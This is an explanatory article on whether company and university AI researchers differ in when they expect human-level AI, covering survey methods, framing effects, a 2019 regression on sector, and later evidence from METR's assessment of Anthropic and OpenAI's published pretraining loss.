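# Industry and academic AI researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI arrives

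## What the surveys ask and who counts as an industry researcher

Human-level AI is, roughly, AI that can do every kind of work people do at least as well as they can. Since 2016, several research teams have surveyed people who publish on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The teams ask when respondents expect human-level AI to arrive and pool the answers into a single date. Some respondents work for companies and others for universities. The teams rarely set out to compare the two groups, so most of the data for comparing them is in appendices and breakdowns compiled for other purposes.

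Comparing industry and academic forecasts matters to anyone deciding whose forecast to trust. Suppose company researchers expect human-level AI ten years sooner than university researchers do. Some of them work with systems that outsiders have not seen, so they may be better informed. If so, a ministry planning for the labor market should give their forecasts more weight. But companies may also attract people who already expected early arrival, or working at a company may change what people believe. In either case, the difference would be weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. If the two groups' forecasts don't differ, readers can ignore where a forecaster works.

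An industry researcher, or company researcher, is someone whose main employer is a company. These companies include banks and start-ups as well as the frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models. An academic researcher, or university researcher, has a main post at a university or public research institute. Doctoral students count as academic researchers in surveys that include them. A group's 50% date is the year by which the group gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. The sector gap is the university group's 50% date minus the company group's, so it is positive when company researchers expect the event sooner.

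### The five main surveys

Three of the main surveys form one series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran with academic co-authors in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reported the other two. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people attending three conferences in the summer of 2018, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed conference authors in late 2019.

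| Survey | Fielded | Population | Respondents | Definition of human-level AI | Pooled 50% date | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | May–June 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 (21% response) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | Coded from public profiles |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | July–August 2018 | Attendees of ICML, IJCAI and HLAI | 164 complete | 90% or 99% of paid human tasks, at a typical human's level | 2043 (90%), 2068 (99%) | Employer and job title on the form; analysis by job role only |
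| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019, with a correction in March 2020 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2018 | 524 (20% response), 289 with usable forecasts | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 | Coded from public information |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 (17% response) | As in 2016 | 2060 | None reported |
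| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors of 2022 papers at six venues | 2,778 (15% response) | As in 2016 | 2047 | Coded from public data for a sample of 369 |

NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML are two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 round added four other venues. HLAI was a smaller gathering for people working on human-level AI. Its attendees predicted earlier dates than the rest of the 2018 sample, so how a survey finds its respondents can affect the forecast date. The two dates in that row come from adding answers of 25 and 50 years to 2018.

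Four of the five surveys invited only researchers who had recently published at certain venues, so "industry" in these data means company researchers who publish. All five surveys are at least three years old, and their forecasts reflect what researchers thought at the time.

### What counts as human-level AI

ESPAI's main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to assume that science continues without major disruption, to leave out tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. HLMI could therefore exist while most firms still employed people for most things.

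A smaller, randomly chosen group of ESPAI respondents instead answered questions about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI and FAOL look like nearly the same event, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task ought to beat them at every occupation too.

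In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave their new respondents a weaker definition of "human-level machine intelligence". It is reached when machines can collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do each task in 2019. The tasks come from O\*NET, a widely used database of what occupations involve. This definition allows machines to fall short on up to a tenth of the tasks and has no cost requirement.

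The 2018 answers illustrate how much such a threshold can matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents put an even chance on a collection of specialized AI systems handling 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. It mattered less whether a single broad system did the work instead. The median answers for a single system were 32.5 years at the 90% threshold and 50 years at 99%.

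The 2019 survey's date was 2060, close to ESPAI's 2061 in the 2016 round and 2060 in the 2022 round, although its weaker definition would be expected to give a much earlier date. Zhang and colleagues also gave the original, stricter definition again to people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the shift was not statistically significant in so small a group. None of the five surveys randomly assigned respondents to the strict or the weak definition, so the definition's effect on the date is unknown. Because the definitions differ, a gap between industry and academic researchers in the 2019 data would concern a different event from a gap in the 2023 data.

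### From three answers to a group's date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a time and a probability, and is randomly assigned one of two framings with equal odds. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent gives the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years framing, the respondent gives the chance that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) contains the exact wording.

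The analysts then fit a curve to the three points. They use the cumulative gamma distribution, a curve F(t) that starts at zero today and climbs toward 100% as the years t go by. Two numbers fix it. The shape k governs whether the climb begins at once or after a delay, and the scale θ, in years, stretches the curve along the time axis. For each respondent the analysts choose the k and θ that make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible:

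[F(t₁) − p₁]² + [F(t₂) − p₂]² + [F(t₃) − p₃]²

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass exactly through three points, so the fit only approximates each person's answers. But it gives every respondent a probability for every year, whichever framing they received.

The teams combine these individual curves differently. For each future year, ESPAI takes the mean of the respondents' values of F(t), and the group's 50% date is the year in which this averaged curve crosses 50%. Zhang and colleagues take the median shape parameter and, separately, the median scale parameter, and draw one gamma curve from the two.

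Two invented respondents show the difference. Ana answers 5, 17 and 39 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% probabilities, and Ben answers 21, 67 and 156. Both sets of answers fit a gamma curve of shape 2 almost exactly, F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ), with a scale θ of 10 years for Ana and 40 for Ben. ESPAI's method averages the two curves. At 31 years Ana's curve is at 82% and Ben's is at 18%, so the average reaches 50% there. The other method takes the median of each parameter, which for two respondents is the midpoint. This gives a curve with shape 2 and scale 25, which reaches 50% at 42 years.

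| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (shape 2, scale 10) | 5 | 17 | 39 |
| Ben (shape 2, scale 40) | 21 | 67 | 156 |
| Average of probabilities | 8 | 31 | 120 |
| Median parameters (shape 2, scale 25) | 13 | 42 | 97 |

The two methods give dates eleven years apart for the same two people. The averaged curve is also flatter, reaching 10% sooner and 90% later, and Zhang and colleagues saw that pattern in their real data. They preferred median parameters because earlier studies had found the method more accurate and because outliers affect it less. In large samples, the choice has made little difference to the 50% date. For the 2016 responses, averaging gives 2061 and median parameters give 2058. The choice could matter more in a breakdown by sector, which splits a sample into smaller and perhaps more lopsided groups. An analyst comparing the groups' dates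 therefore has to use the same method for both.

Fitting a gamma curve also assumes that the event will happen eventually, but some respondents think it never will. For the 2023 round, the ESPAI team converted "never" to 100 million years, which keeps these respondents in the average with a probability near zero in any year of interest. If a tenth of a group answers "never", the other nine-tenths must average about 56% before the group average reaches 50%. Two sectors with the same typical forecast could therefore have different averages simply because more people in one of them answered "never". Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer beyond 5,000 years as "never" and excluded it from the numerical analysis. Of their 164 respondents, 15 gave at least one such answer.

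### How far the wording moves the date

In the 2023 round, 875 people were given fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become that likely. Their answers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years. Another 837 people were given fixed numbers of years and asked how likely HLMI would be by then, and their answers put the 50% chance at 34 years. The two framings measure the same belief at different points, so a perfectly consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both. The published date of 2047, or 24 years, combines the two results.

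The effect ran in the same direction in 2016, 2019 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for 2019 in a regression on the logarithm of years, and their coefficient of −0.570 implies that the fixed-probabilities framing gives waiting times about 43% shorter. (They report 57%, which is the share of the waiting time that remains.) In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint on the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not know which framing is more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight.

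Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes the forecast date much later. The combined forecast of the 774 people who answered about FAOL in 2023 gave it a 50% chance by 2116, about 70 years after the HLMI date. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey.

Grace and colleagues offered several possible reasons in the preprint but could not choose among them. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without disruption. The FAOL question follows several questions about particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and thinking through examples may make people more cautious. Respondents may also picture physical work when they read "occupation", or forecast adoption despite being told not to.

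A gap of five or ten years between company and university researchers would be smaller than the 17-year difference that comes from turning one question around. Within a single ESPAI round, random assignment gives some protection against this framing effect, because about half of each sector should get each version, although chance can leave a small group unbalanced. Comparisons across surveys lack that protection. If one poll asks company staff by what year HLMI becomes 50% likely, and another asks professors how likely HLMI is within 20 years, the results may differ widely even if the two groups think alike.

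### How surveys assign people to a sector

The most direct way to identify industry researchers is to ask respondents where they work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for employer and job title, but in their analysis they grouped respondents by role, as graduate students, academics, researchers, engineers, executives or founders. A "researcher" in that scheme may work for Google or for a national laboratory, so the published results can't be used to compare sectors.

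The other teams looked up their respondents. Grace and colleagues used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar for the 2016 survey, and Zhang and colleagues searched public information online for all their respondents. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues coded a random sample of 369 respondents, using what they called best guesses from public data. Not all of the 369 had received the HLMI question. The breakdown of HLMI forecasts by citation count, which needs the same kind of lookup, covers 229 people, and a breakdown by sector would probably cover a similar number. The team published an industry–academia split for its questions about AI's effects on humanity, but not for its questions about timing.

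An analyst could also classify respondents by the domain of their email addresses. This takes little effort and covers everyone, since invitations go out by email. But people often keep a university address after leaving the job it came with, and a personal address doesn't identify an employer.

Researchers with posts in both academia and industry are hard to classify under any of these methods. In the 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, so at least 3% worked in both. In 2019 the shares were 80% and 35%, so at least 15% worked in both. Zhang and colleagues' regression has a single term for an academic workplace. If that term covers everyone with a university post, it counts professors who also work at a company as academics, and the comparison group is only the 20% or so with no university post. If people with joint posts forecast more like their company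 colleagues, the regression would then understate the gap between academia and industry.

Doctoral students made up a third of the 2019 respondents. A student who spends the summer as a company intern still has a main post at a university, but a public profile may list both. Counting that student as an academic also makes some explanations of the forecasts harder to test. For example, seeing a company's internal systems might shorten a person's forecast, and an intern has had some of that exposure.

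Respondents who have just changed jobs are hard to classify because their affiliations and forecasts were recorded at different times. ESPAI's 2023 invitations went to people who had published papers in 2022, and the affiliation printed on a paper can be older than the paper. The 2016 team collected citation counts and seniority in February 2017, more than seven months after its survey closed, so a profile from that month could show an employer the respondent joined after making the forecast. Even a correct industry label can be misleading, because someone who left a university for a company a few weeks earlier formed most of their views at the university.

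The company category includes both researchers who train the largest models at frontier laboratories and those who detect fraud at banks, and none of the five surveys published a separate 50% date for frontier laboratories. Suppose a tenth of the company respondents worked at such laboratories and expected HLMI 20 years earlier than university researchers did, while the rest agreed with the university researchers. The average of the company researchers' individual dates would then be only two years earlier than the university average.

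## The view that sector makes little difference to forecasts

The simplest view is that industry and academic researchers' forecasts barely differ. People who publish at the same conferences have mostly had similar training, and they read and review one another's papers. Some hold posts in both sectors at once. They therefore have much the same evidence about when HLMI will arrive, so where they work should make little difference to the date they expect.

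Several other facts about a researcher's career also predict little about their forecast. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of citation count or years in the field on the expected date of HLMI. Researchers who had published at the two conferences covered in earlier rounds gave a date within about three months of that given by researchers who had published only at the four added venues. Region mattered much more, as respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. The surveys can therefore detect differences between groups, and someone who holds this view can argue that an employer effect as large as the regional one would have been noticed. But such an effect may have been missed because the team looked up employers for only 369 people, while the regional comparison covered about 1,600.

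Respondents don't seem to think of the field as divided into camps either. In the 2023 survey, 671 of them said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Grace and colleagues did not split these answers by employer, though, and company researchers may have been thinking of other company researchers as typical.

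All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test needs an estimate of how forecasts vary by employer, and the published survey results include very little on that.

### The 2016 survey

The 2016 team recorded where its respondents worked, but later papers compare their findings on timing with the 2016 results by region and question framing. Zhang and colleagues noted that both effects in their 2019 data matched the 2016 results, and Grace and colleagues found the regional difference in all three ESPAI rounds. Neither paper cites a 2016 result on how forecasts varied by employer.

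Zhang and colleagues also used the 2016 demographic data when they contacted the same people again in 2019. To check whether those who responded a second time differed from those who did not, they compared gender, citations, the year a person began a doctorate and the place of the first degree, but did not include workplace. The later papers therefore give neither the direction nor the size of the sector gap for 2016.

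### The 2019 regression

In the supplement to their paper on the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues ran three regressions on the fitted 50% dates of 289 respondents to see which characteristics went with longer or shorter forecasts. The first used demographic variables: gender, years since the first degree and the region where the respondent took it. The second used career variables, including citations, familiarity with AI safety and whether the respondent worked in academia. The third used both sets, plus the question's framing and how good or bad the respondent expected human-level AI to be.

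The outcome in each regression is the natural logarithm of the waiting time in years. The table's heading calls the outcome a year, but the first model's intercept of 4.208 corresponds to 67 years, which only makes sense as a wait. A coefficient b multiplies the wait by e^b, so a coefficient of 0.176 means a wait 19% longer (e^0.176 = 1.19).

| Predictor | Model | Coefficient (standard error) | Waiting time |
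|---|---|---|---|
| Academic workplace | Career | +0.087 (0.174) | 9% longer |
| Academic workplace | Full | +0.176 (0.177) | 19% longer |
| First degree in Asia, compared with North America | Demographic | −0.472 (0.229) | 38% shorter |
| First degree in Asia, compared with North America | Full | −0.495 (0.230) | 39% shorter |
| Fixed-probabilities framing | Full | −0.570 (0.195) | 43% shorter |

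In both models, academics expected human-level AI later than company researchers did, but the coefficient is no larger than its standard error, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If a company researcher expects to wait 40 years, the career model's estimate for an otherwise similar academic is 44 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 61. The full model's estimate is 48 years, with an interval from 34 to 67. Both intervals range from several years sooner than the company researcher's forecast to decades later.

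The percentages in the paper's main text differ from those above. The text describes the forecasts of people with Asian degrees as 49% shorter and attributes this to the demographic model, but that model's coefficient of −0.472 implies 38%. The 49% matches the full model's coefficient of −0.495 read directly as a percentage, without calculating e^b. Reading the framing coefficient of −0.570 the same way gives the 57% in the text. The share of the wait that remains is also 57%, but the direct reading is the likelier source. The text also describes framing as the only significant predictor in the full model, although the table marks the Asian coefficient as significant there too. These discrepancies don't affect the sector estimate, which the main text doesn't mention.

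The full model has more than a dozen predictors, so one or two may look significant by luck. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each result as the number of tests grows. Zhang and colleagues found that none of their significant results would remain significant after the correction, and they ask anyone who cites the results to mention this. The sector estimate was not significant even without the correction, but that is weak evidence that sector makes no difference. The framing effect also loses significance after the correction, yet it is almost certainly real, since respondents received their framing at random and the three ESPAI rounds all found the same effect. A real sector gap could likewise fail to reach significance in these data.

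### A poor guide to individuals, an uncertain guide to groups

"Sector makes little difference" can mean that a researcher's employer is a poor guide to their forecast, or that the two groups' 50% dates are close together. The 2019 data support the first claim much better than the second.

The reason is that individual forecasts vary so widely. For a yes-or-no predictor such as academic workplace, the standard error of a regression coefficient is roughly

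s / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of respondents, p is the share who are academics, and s is the standard deviation of the individual differences that the model leaves unexplained. With n = 289, p = 0.8 and a standard error of 0.177, s comes to about 1.2 on the logarithmic scale. Since e^1.2 is 3.3, a respondent one standard deviation above the average expects to wait more than three times as long as an average respondent with the same characteristics.

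Employer makes little difference compared with how widely individual forecasts vary. Even at the top of the full model's interval, where academics would expect to wait 69% longer than company researchers, employer would account for only about 3% of the variation between individuals. Knowing where a researcher works would therefore barely help someone guess their forecast.

The groups' averages could still be far apart, because averaging removes most of the individual variation. A wait 69% longer than 40 years is 27 years longer, which would be a very large sector gap. The regression puts some limit on the gap. Respondents with North American degrees expected to wait 60% longer than those with Asian degrees in the demographic model, and 64% longer in the full model. A 60% sector gap lies just outside the career model's interval, which ends at 53%, but a 64% gap lies just inside the full model's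 interval. The 2019 data therefore make a sector gap as large as the regional one unlikely, but don't rule it out.

The uncertain coding of joint posts may also make the gap look smaller than it is. The survey dates from 2019, before ChatGPT and the large public and private investment that followed it, so it cannot show whether company and university researchers' forecasts have diverged since.

### The two surveys of 2022

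Grace and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI in a single article. They compare all the rounds by region, but their comparisons by employer use only 2023 data, so the article has no 2022 sector result for timing or outcomes. It reports the 461 usable HLMI forecasts from 2022 only as a pooled date.

A second survey that year, the NLP Community Metasurvey by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), polled people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. It had 327 participants from a target population of 6,323 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of participants agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

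A question of that kind can't measure the sector gap, however one divides the answers. A respondent who expects HLMI in 2035 and another who expects it in 2090 could both agree with the statement or both disagree. The same holds for agree-or-disagree questions about general AI or about how far larger models will get. More frequent agreement among company researchers might suggest that they expect HLMI sooner, but it would not confirm this or show by how many years.

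### What the 2023 survey reported

The 2023 round had more respondents than the other four main surveys combined, so it offered the best chance of a usable sector estimate. Grace and colleagues checked whether demographic data, including employer, were associated with beliefs about HLMI. They report the result in one sentence, which differs between the paper's two versions.

Grace and colleagues wrote in the preprint that most demographic factors "showed minimal influence", but in the journal article they wrote that most factors "did not show a statistically significant association" with the answers. The preprint's wording means the effect was small, while the journal's allows for an effect of any size that the data were too sparse to distinguish from zero. The journal's wording is safer to rely on because neither version includes the numbers behind the claim.

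Both versions list the same two exceptions: women gave lower probabilities to extreme outcomes, good or bad, and people with Asian degrees expected HLMI sooner. Employer is not listed as one, so it was presumably among the factors without a significant association, but this is an inference from a sentence about "most" factors that covers timing and outcomes together. Neither version includes a coefficient, a sign or a margin of error for employer.

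The appendix has separate HLMI curves by region, years in the field and citation count, but not by employer, although the team had coded employers and citations in the same exercise.

Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized responses online, so a reanalysis by sector is possible in principle. An analyst would calculate a 50% date for each sector by ESPAI's usual method, then repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the respondents to get a margin of error for the gap between sectors. But an outsider can't look up anonymous respondents' employers, so the analyst would need the team's sector codes for its sample of 369.

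### Why agreement on outcomes is not agreement on timing

Grace and colleagues do publish a comparison by employer for another question, in which respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answers, in percent, were as follows.

| Long-run effect | Company researchers | University researchers | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
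|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| On balance good | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| On balance bad | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Extremely bad | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Company researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics, but both groups gave the worst outcome a median probability of 5%. The median was also 5% in both sectors on separate questions about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. Grace and colleagues cite this similarity as part of their evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and it supports that claim.

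Similar answers from the two sectors about the long-run effects of HLMI do not show that they agree about HLMI in general. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, so their answers don't show when they expect it. Someone who expects HLMI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2100 can both give a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. One version of the extinction question covers only the next 100 years, but even then a forecaster who expects HLMI in 2040 and one who expects it in 2060 would both be leaving more than half a century for things to go wrong.

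In the regional results, people with Asian degrees expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others, but both groups gave a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast date of HLMI also moved 13 years earlier, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome is 5% for every group in the published breakdown, including people who had thought a lot about the question and people who had not. Respondents tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay the same when opinions change. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the mean fell from 14% to 9% while the median did not change. Matching medians are therefore fairly weak evidence that groups agree, even about outcomes.

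Company researchers were slightly more optimistic than academics, but the 2019 regression showed no significant association between optimism and earlier forecasts, even though people with Asian degrees were both more hopeful and earlier in their forecasts. Zhang and colleagues scored each respondent's expected outcome from −2 to 2 and included it in the full model, where its coefficient was −0.028. An outlook one point more favorable therefore went with a wait only about 3% shorter.

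It is also hard to know how reliable the difference in optimism is, because the article does not give the number of company researchers behind the medians. A median of 12.75 is unusual for a question that most people answer in multiples of five, and it may be the midpoint between two neighboring answers. If so, one more or one fewer respondent could have changed it.

### Which company researchers answered

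Every comparison so far covers only the researchers who replied, and in 2023 company researchers replied less often. Grace and colleagues looked up 589 people who had not responded to the invitation, and found that company researchers' share of respondents was 61% of their share of this group. This implies that roughly 10% of the company researchers on the mailing list took part, compared with 15% of everyone on it. The $50 payment may have meant more to doctoral students than to company staff.

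The pattern was different in 2019. Zhang and colleagues looked up 446 non-respondents and found that 36% had an industry post, compared with 35% of respondents. Academic posts were more common among respondents (80%) than among non-respondents (68%).

The view holds up well in the limited sense that a shortage of company researchers among a survey's respondents has little effect on the pooled date, even if the sectors disagree. For example, if 30% of the non-respondents in 2023 worked for companies, then about 18% of the respondents did, and about 28% of everyone invited. If company researchers expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics, the average of the respondents' individual dates would be only one year later than the average for everyone invited.

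The sector gap is more vulnerable to bias from who chose to respond. It is accurate if the company researchers who answered think like those who did not. If those who expected HLMI soonest were also the busiest, or the least free to talk about their work, company forecasts would look later than they are and the gap would look smaller. The gap could also look too large if company staff with a strong interest in HLMI were more likely to take the survey. The team tried to limit this self-selection by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Just 7.6% of all respondents had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive, but the team did not publish that share by employer.

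### Sign and size by survey

The table gathers what each survey offers on timing. A positive sign means that company researchers expected human-level AI sooner.

| Survey | Sector estimate for timing | Sign | Size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | None cited in the later papers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | None; analysis by job role | Unknown | Unknown |
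| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, career model | +0.087 (standard error 0.174) | Positive, not significant | Academics' wait 9% longer (22% shorter to 53% longer) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, full model | +0.176 (standard error 0.177) | Positive, not significant | Academics' wait 19% longer (16% shorter to 69% longer) |
| ESPAI 2022 | None in the journal article | Unknown | Unknown |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | Agreement with statements, not dates | Does not apply | Does not apply |
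| ESPAI 2023 | No figure; employer not among the named exceptions | Unknown | Unknown |

Only one result shows which group expects human-level AI sooner, so the evidence can't establish a consistent direction. The two rows for 2019 describe the same 289 people and count as one piece of evidence, which weakly suggests that company researchers expect it sooner. If the same percentages applied to the 24-year wait in the 2023 survey, the gap would be two to five years. That is well below the 17-year gap between the two framings of the HLMI question, and small enough that sector could make little difference for most practical purposes. But the interval around that estimate is wide enough to include a gap of more than a decade.

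## The view that company researchers expect it sooner because they see more

If company researchers do expect human-level AI sooner than university researchers, it may be because they have better evidence. Frontier laboratories use their models for months before release, and they never release some of them. Their researchers know how the largest training runs turned out and can see how much AI speeds up their own work. University researchers mostly have to judge from released models and what the companies choose to publish.

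*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which the forecaster Peter Wildeford makes this argument. He wrote that companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones, and that the acceleration in AI progress is visible only when one counts them. He added that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders can. A professor and a company researcher could therefore use the same model and form different ideas of what it can do.

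Grace (2015) discussed a version of this argument in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* AI researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, but they also reported that most subfields had covered only 5% or 10% of the remaining distance in the previous twenty. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. One possible explanation she gave was that researchers had reasons to expect acceleration which their answers about past progress did not capture, and another was that people badly underestimate how long their own projects will take. Both could also explain a gap between industry and academic forecasts today, since working close to the technology could make a forecaster better informed or overconfident.

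### From private evidence to an earlier date

A researcher who sees a model six months before outsiders do, but expects the same pace of progress as they do, should expect HLMI only about six months sooner. Early access could produce a gap of several years only if what the researcher saw also changed their estimate of the pace.

Suppose everyone thinks HLMI is 24 years away, the wait in the 2023 survey, if progress continues at its historical pace. A company researcher then learns that the pace has doubled. If it stays doubled, the wait falls to 12 years, while outsiders still expect 24. This assumes that HLMI requires a fixed amount of progress. If the speed-up comes from AI helping with AI research, it could grow as the AI improves and shorten the wait further, or it could fade as the easier improvements run out.

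Company researchers may also notice a speed-up well before it looks dramatic from outside. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the algorithmic improvements that make that computing power go further. If capability grows twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, the algorithms must account for all of the extra growth. If they used to supply half of the growth, they must now improve three times as fast.

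Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labor:

speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labor)

Improving algorithms three times as fast then takes a ninefold speed-up in labor. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speed-up in algorithmic progress, which implies a four- to ninefold speed-up in labor. She raises the labor estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, but calls the figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, an outsider looking at a chart of test scores sees progress double, while people inside the company feel as though they do ten days' work in one.

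For this view to hold, the private evidence also has to suggest faster progress, and it may not. A researcher who sees an expensive training run produce disappointing results has learned something discouraging that outsiders don't know.

If this view is right, surveys should find the largest gap at frontier laboratories, while company researchers at banks should forecast much as university researchers do. The gap should also shrink when companies publish their evidence. A gap caused by financial motives, or by who takes company jobs, would not shrink just because a company released data. None of the five main surveys can test these predictions, because none reported a separate forecast date for researchers at frontier laboratories or compared the sectors before and after such a release.

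### What METR saw at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an outside group, examine its internal data. METR reports the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

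METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed when it began in late 2025.

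The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The redactions support the claim that important private evidence exists, since a company would have little reason to hide figures its competitors already knew.

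Some of the best evidence for the view is that METR's team moved toward expecting faster progress after seeing the private data. Mowshowitz reports that they had not expected substantial acceleration beforehand. Something similar happened with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

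METR's team spent eleven weeks among Anthropic's staff and was exposed to their opinions as well as the data, so the data may not explain the whole change. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

It is also unclear how much the private data added to what outsiders could have worked out. Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in the documentation for one of its Haiku models, and Mowshowitz notes that including more recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. In the 24-year example, the wait would be about 14 years at a pace of 1.7 and a little under 13 at 1.9, so an outsider who believed the published estimate would have expected a wait only about a year and a half longer.

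The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) made a stronger objection in response to METR's report, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts started that year. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary Epoch index, without any internal models. OpenAI's pace had doubled in a similar way in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that doubling. Anthropic may therefore have had the same one-time gain a year later. If so, its staff have much less reason to expect the acceleration to build on itself.

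METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up contradicts nostalgebraist's claim, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that estimate. Unlike a university researcher, an Anthropic researcher who has seen those reasons can judge whether nostalgebraist is right.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI released some of its private evidence on November 22, 2026, when its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but judged that shared safety measures were more urgent.

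The post gives a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures are averages per token (a word or part of a word) in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

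Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026. It then fell seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving.

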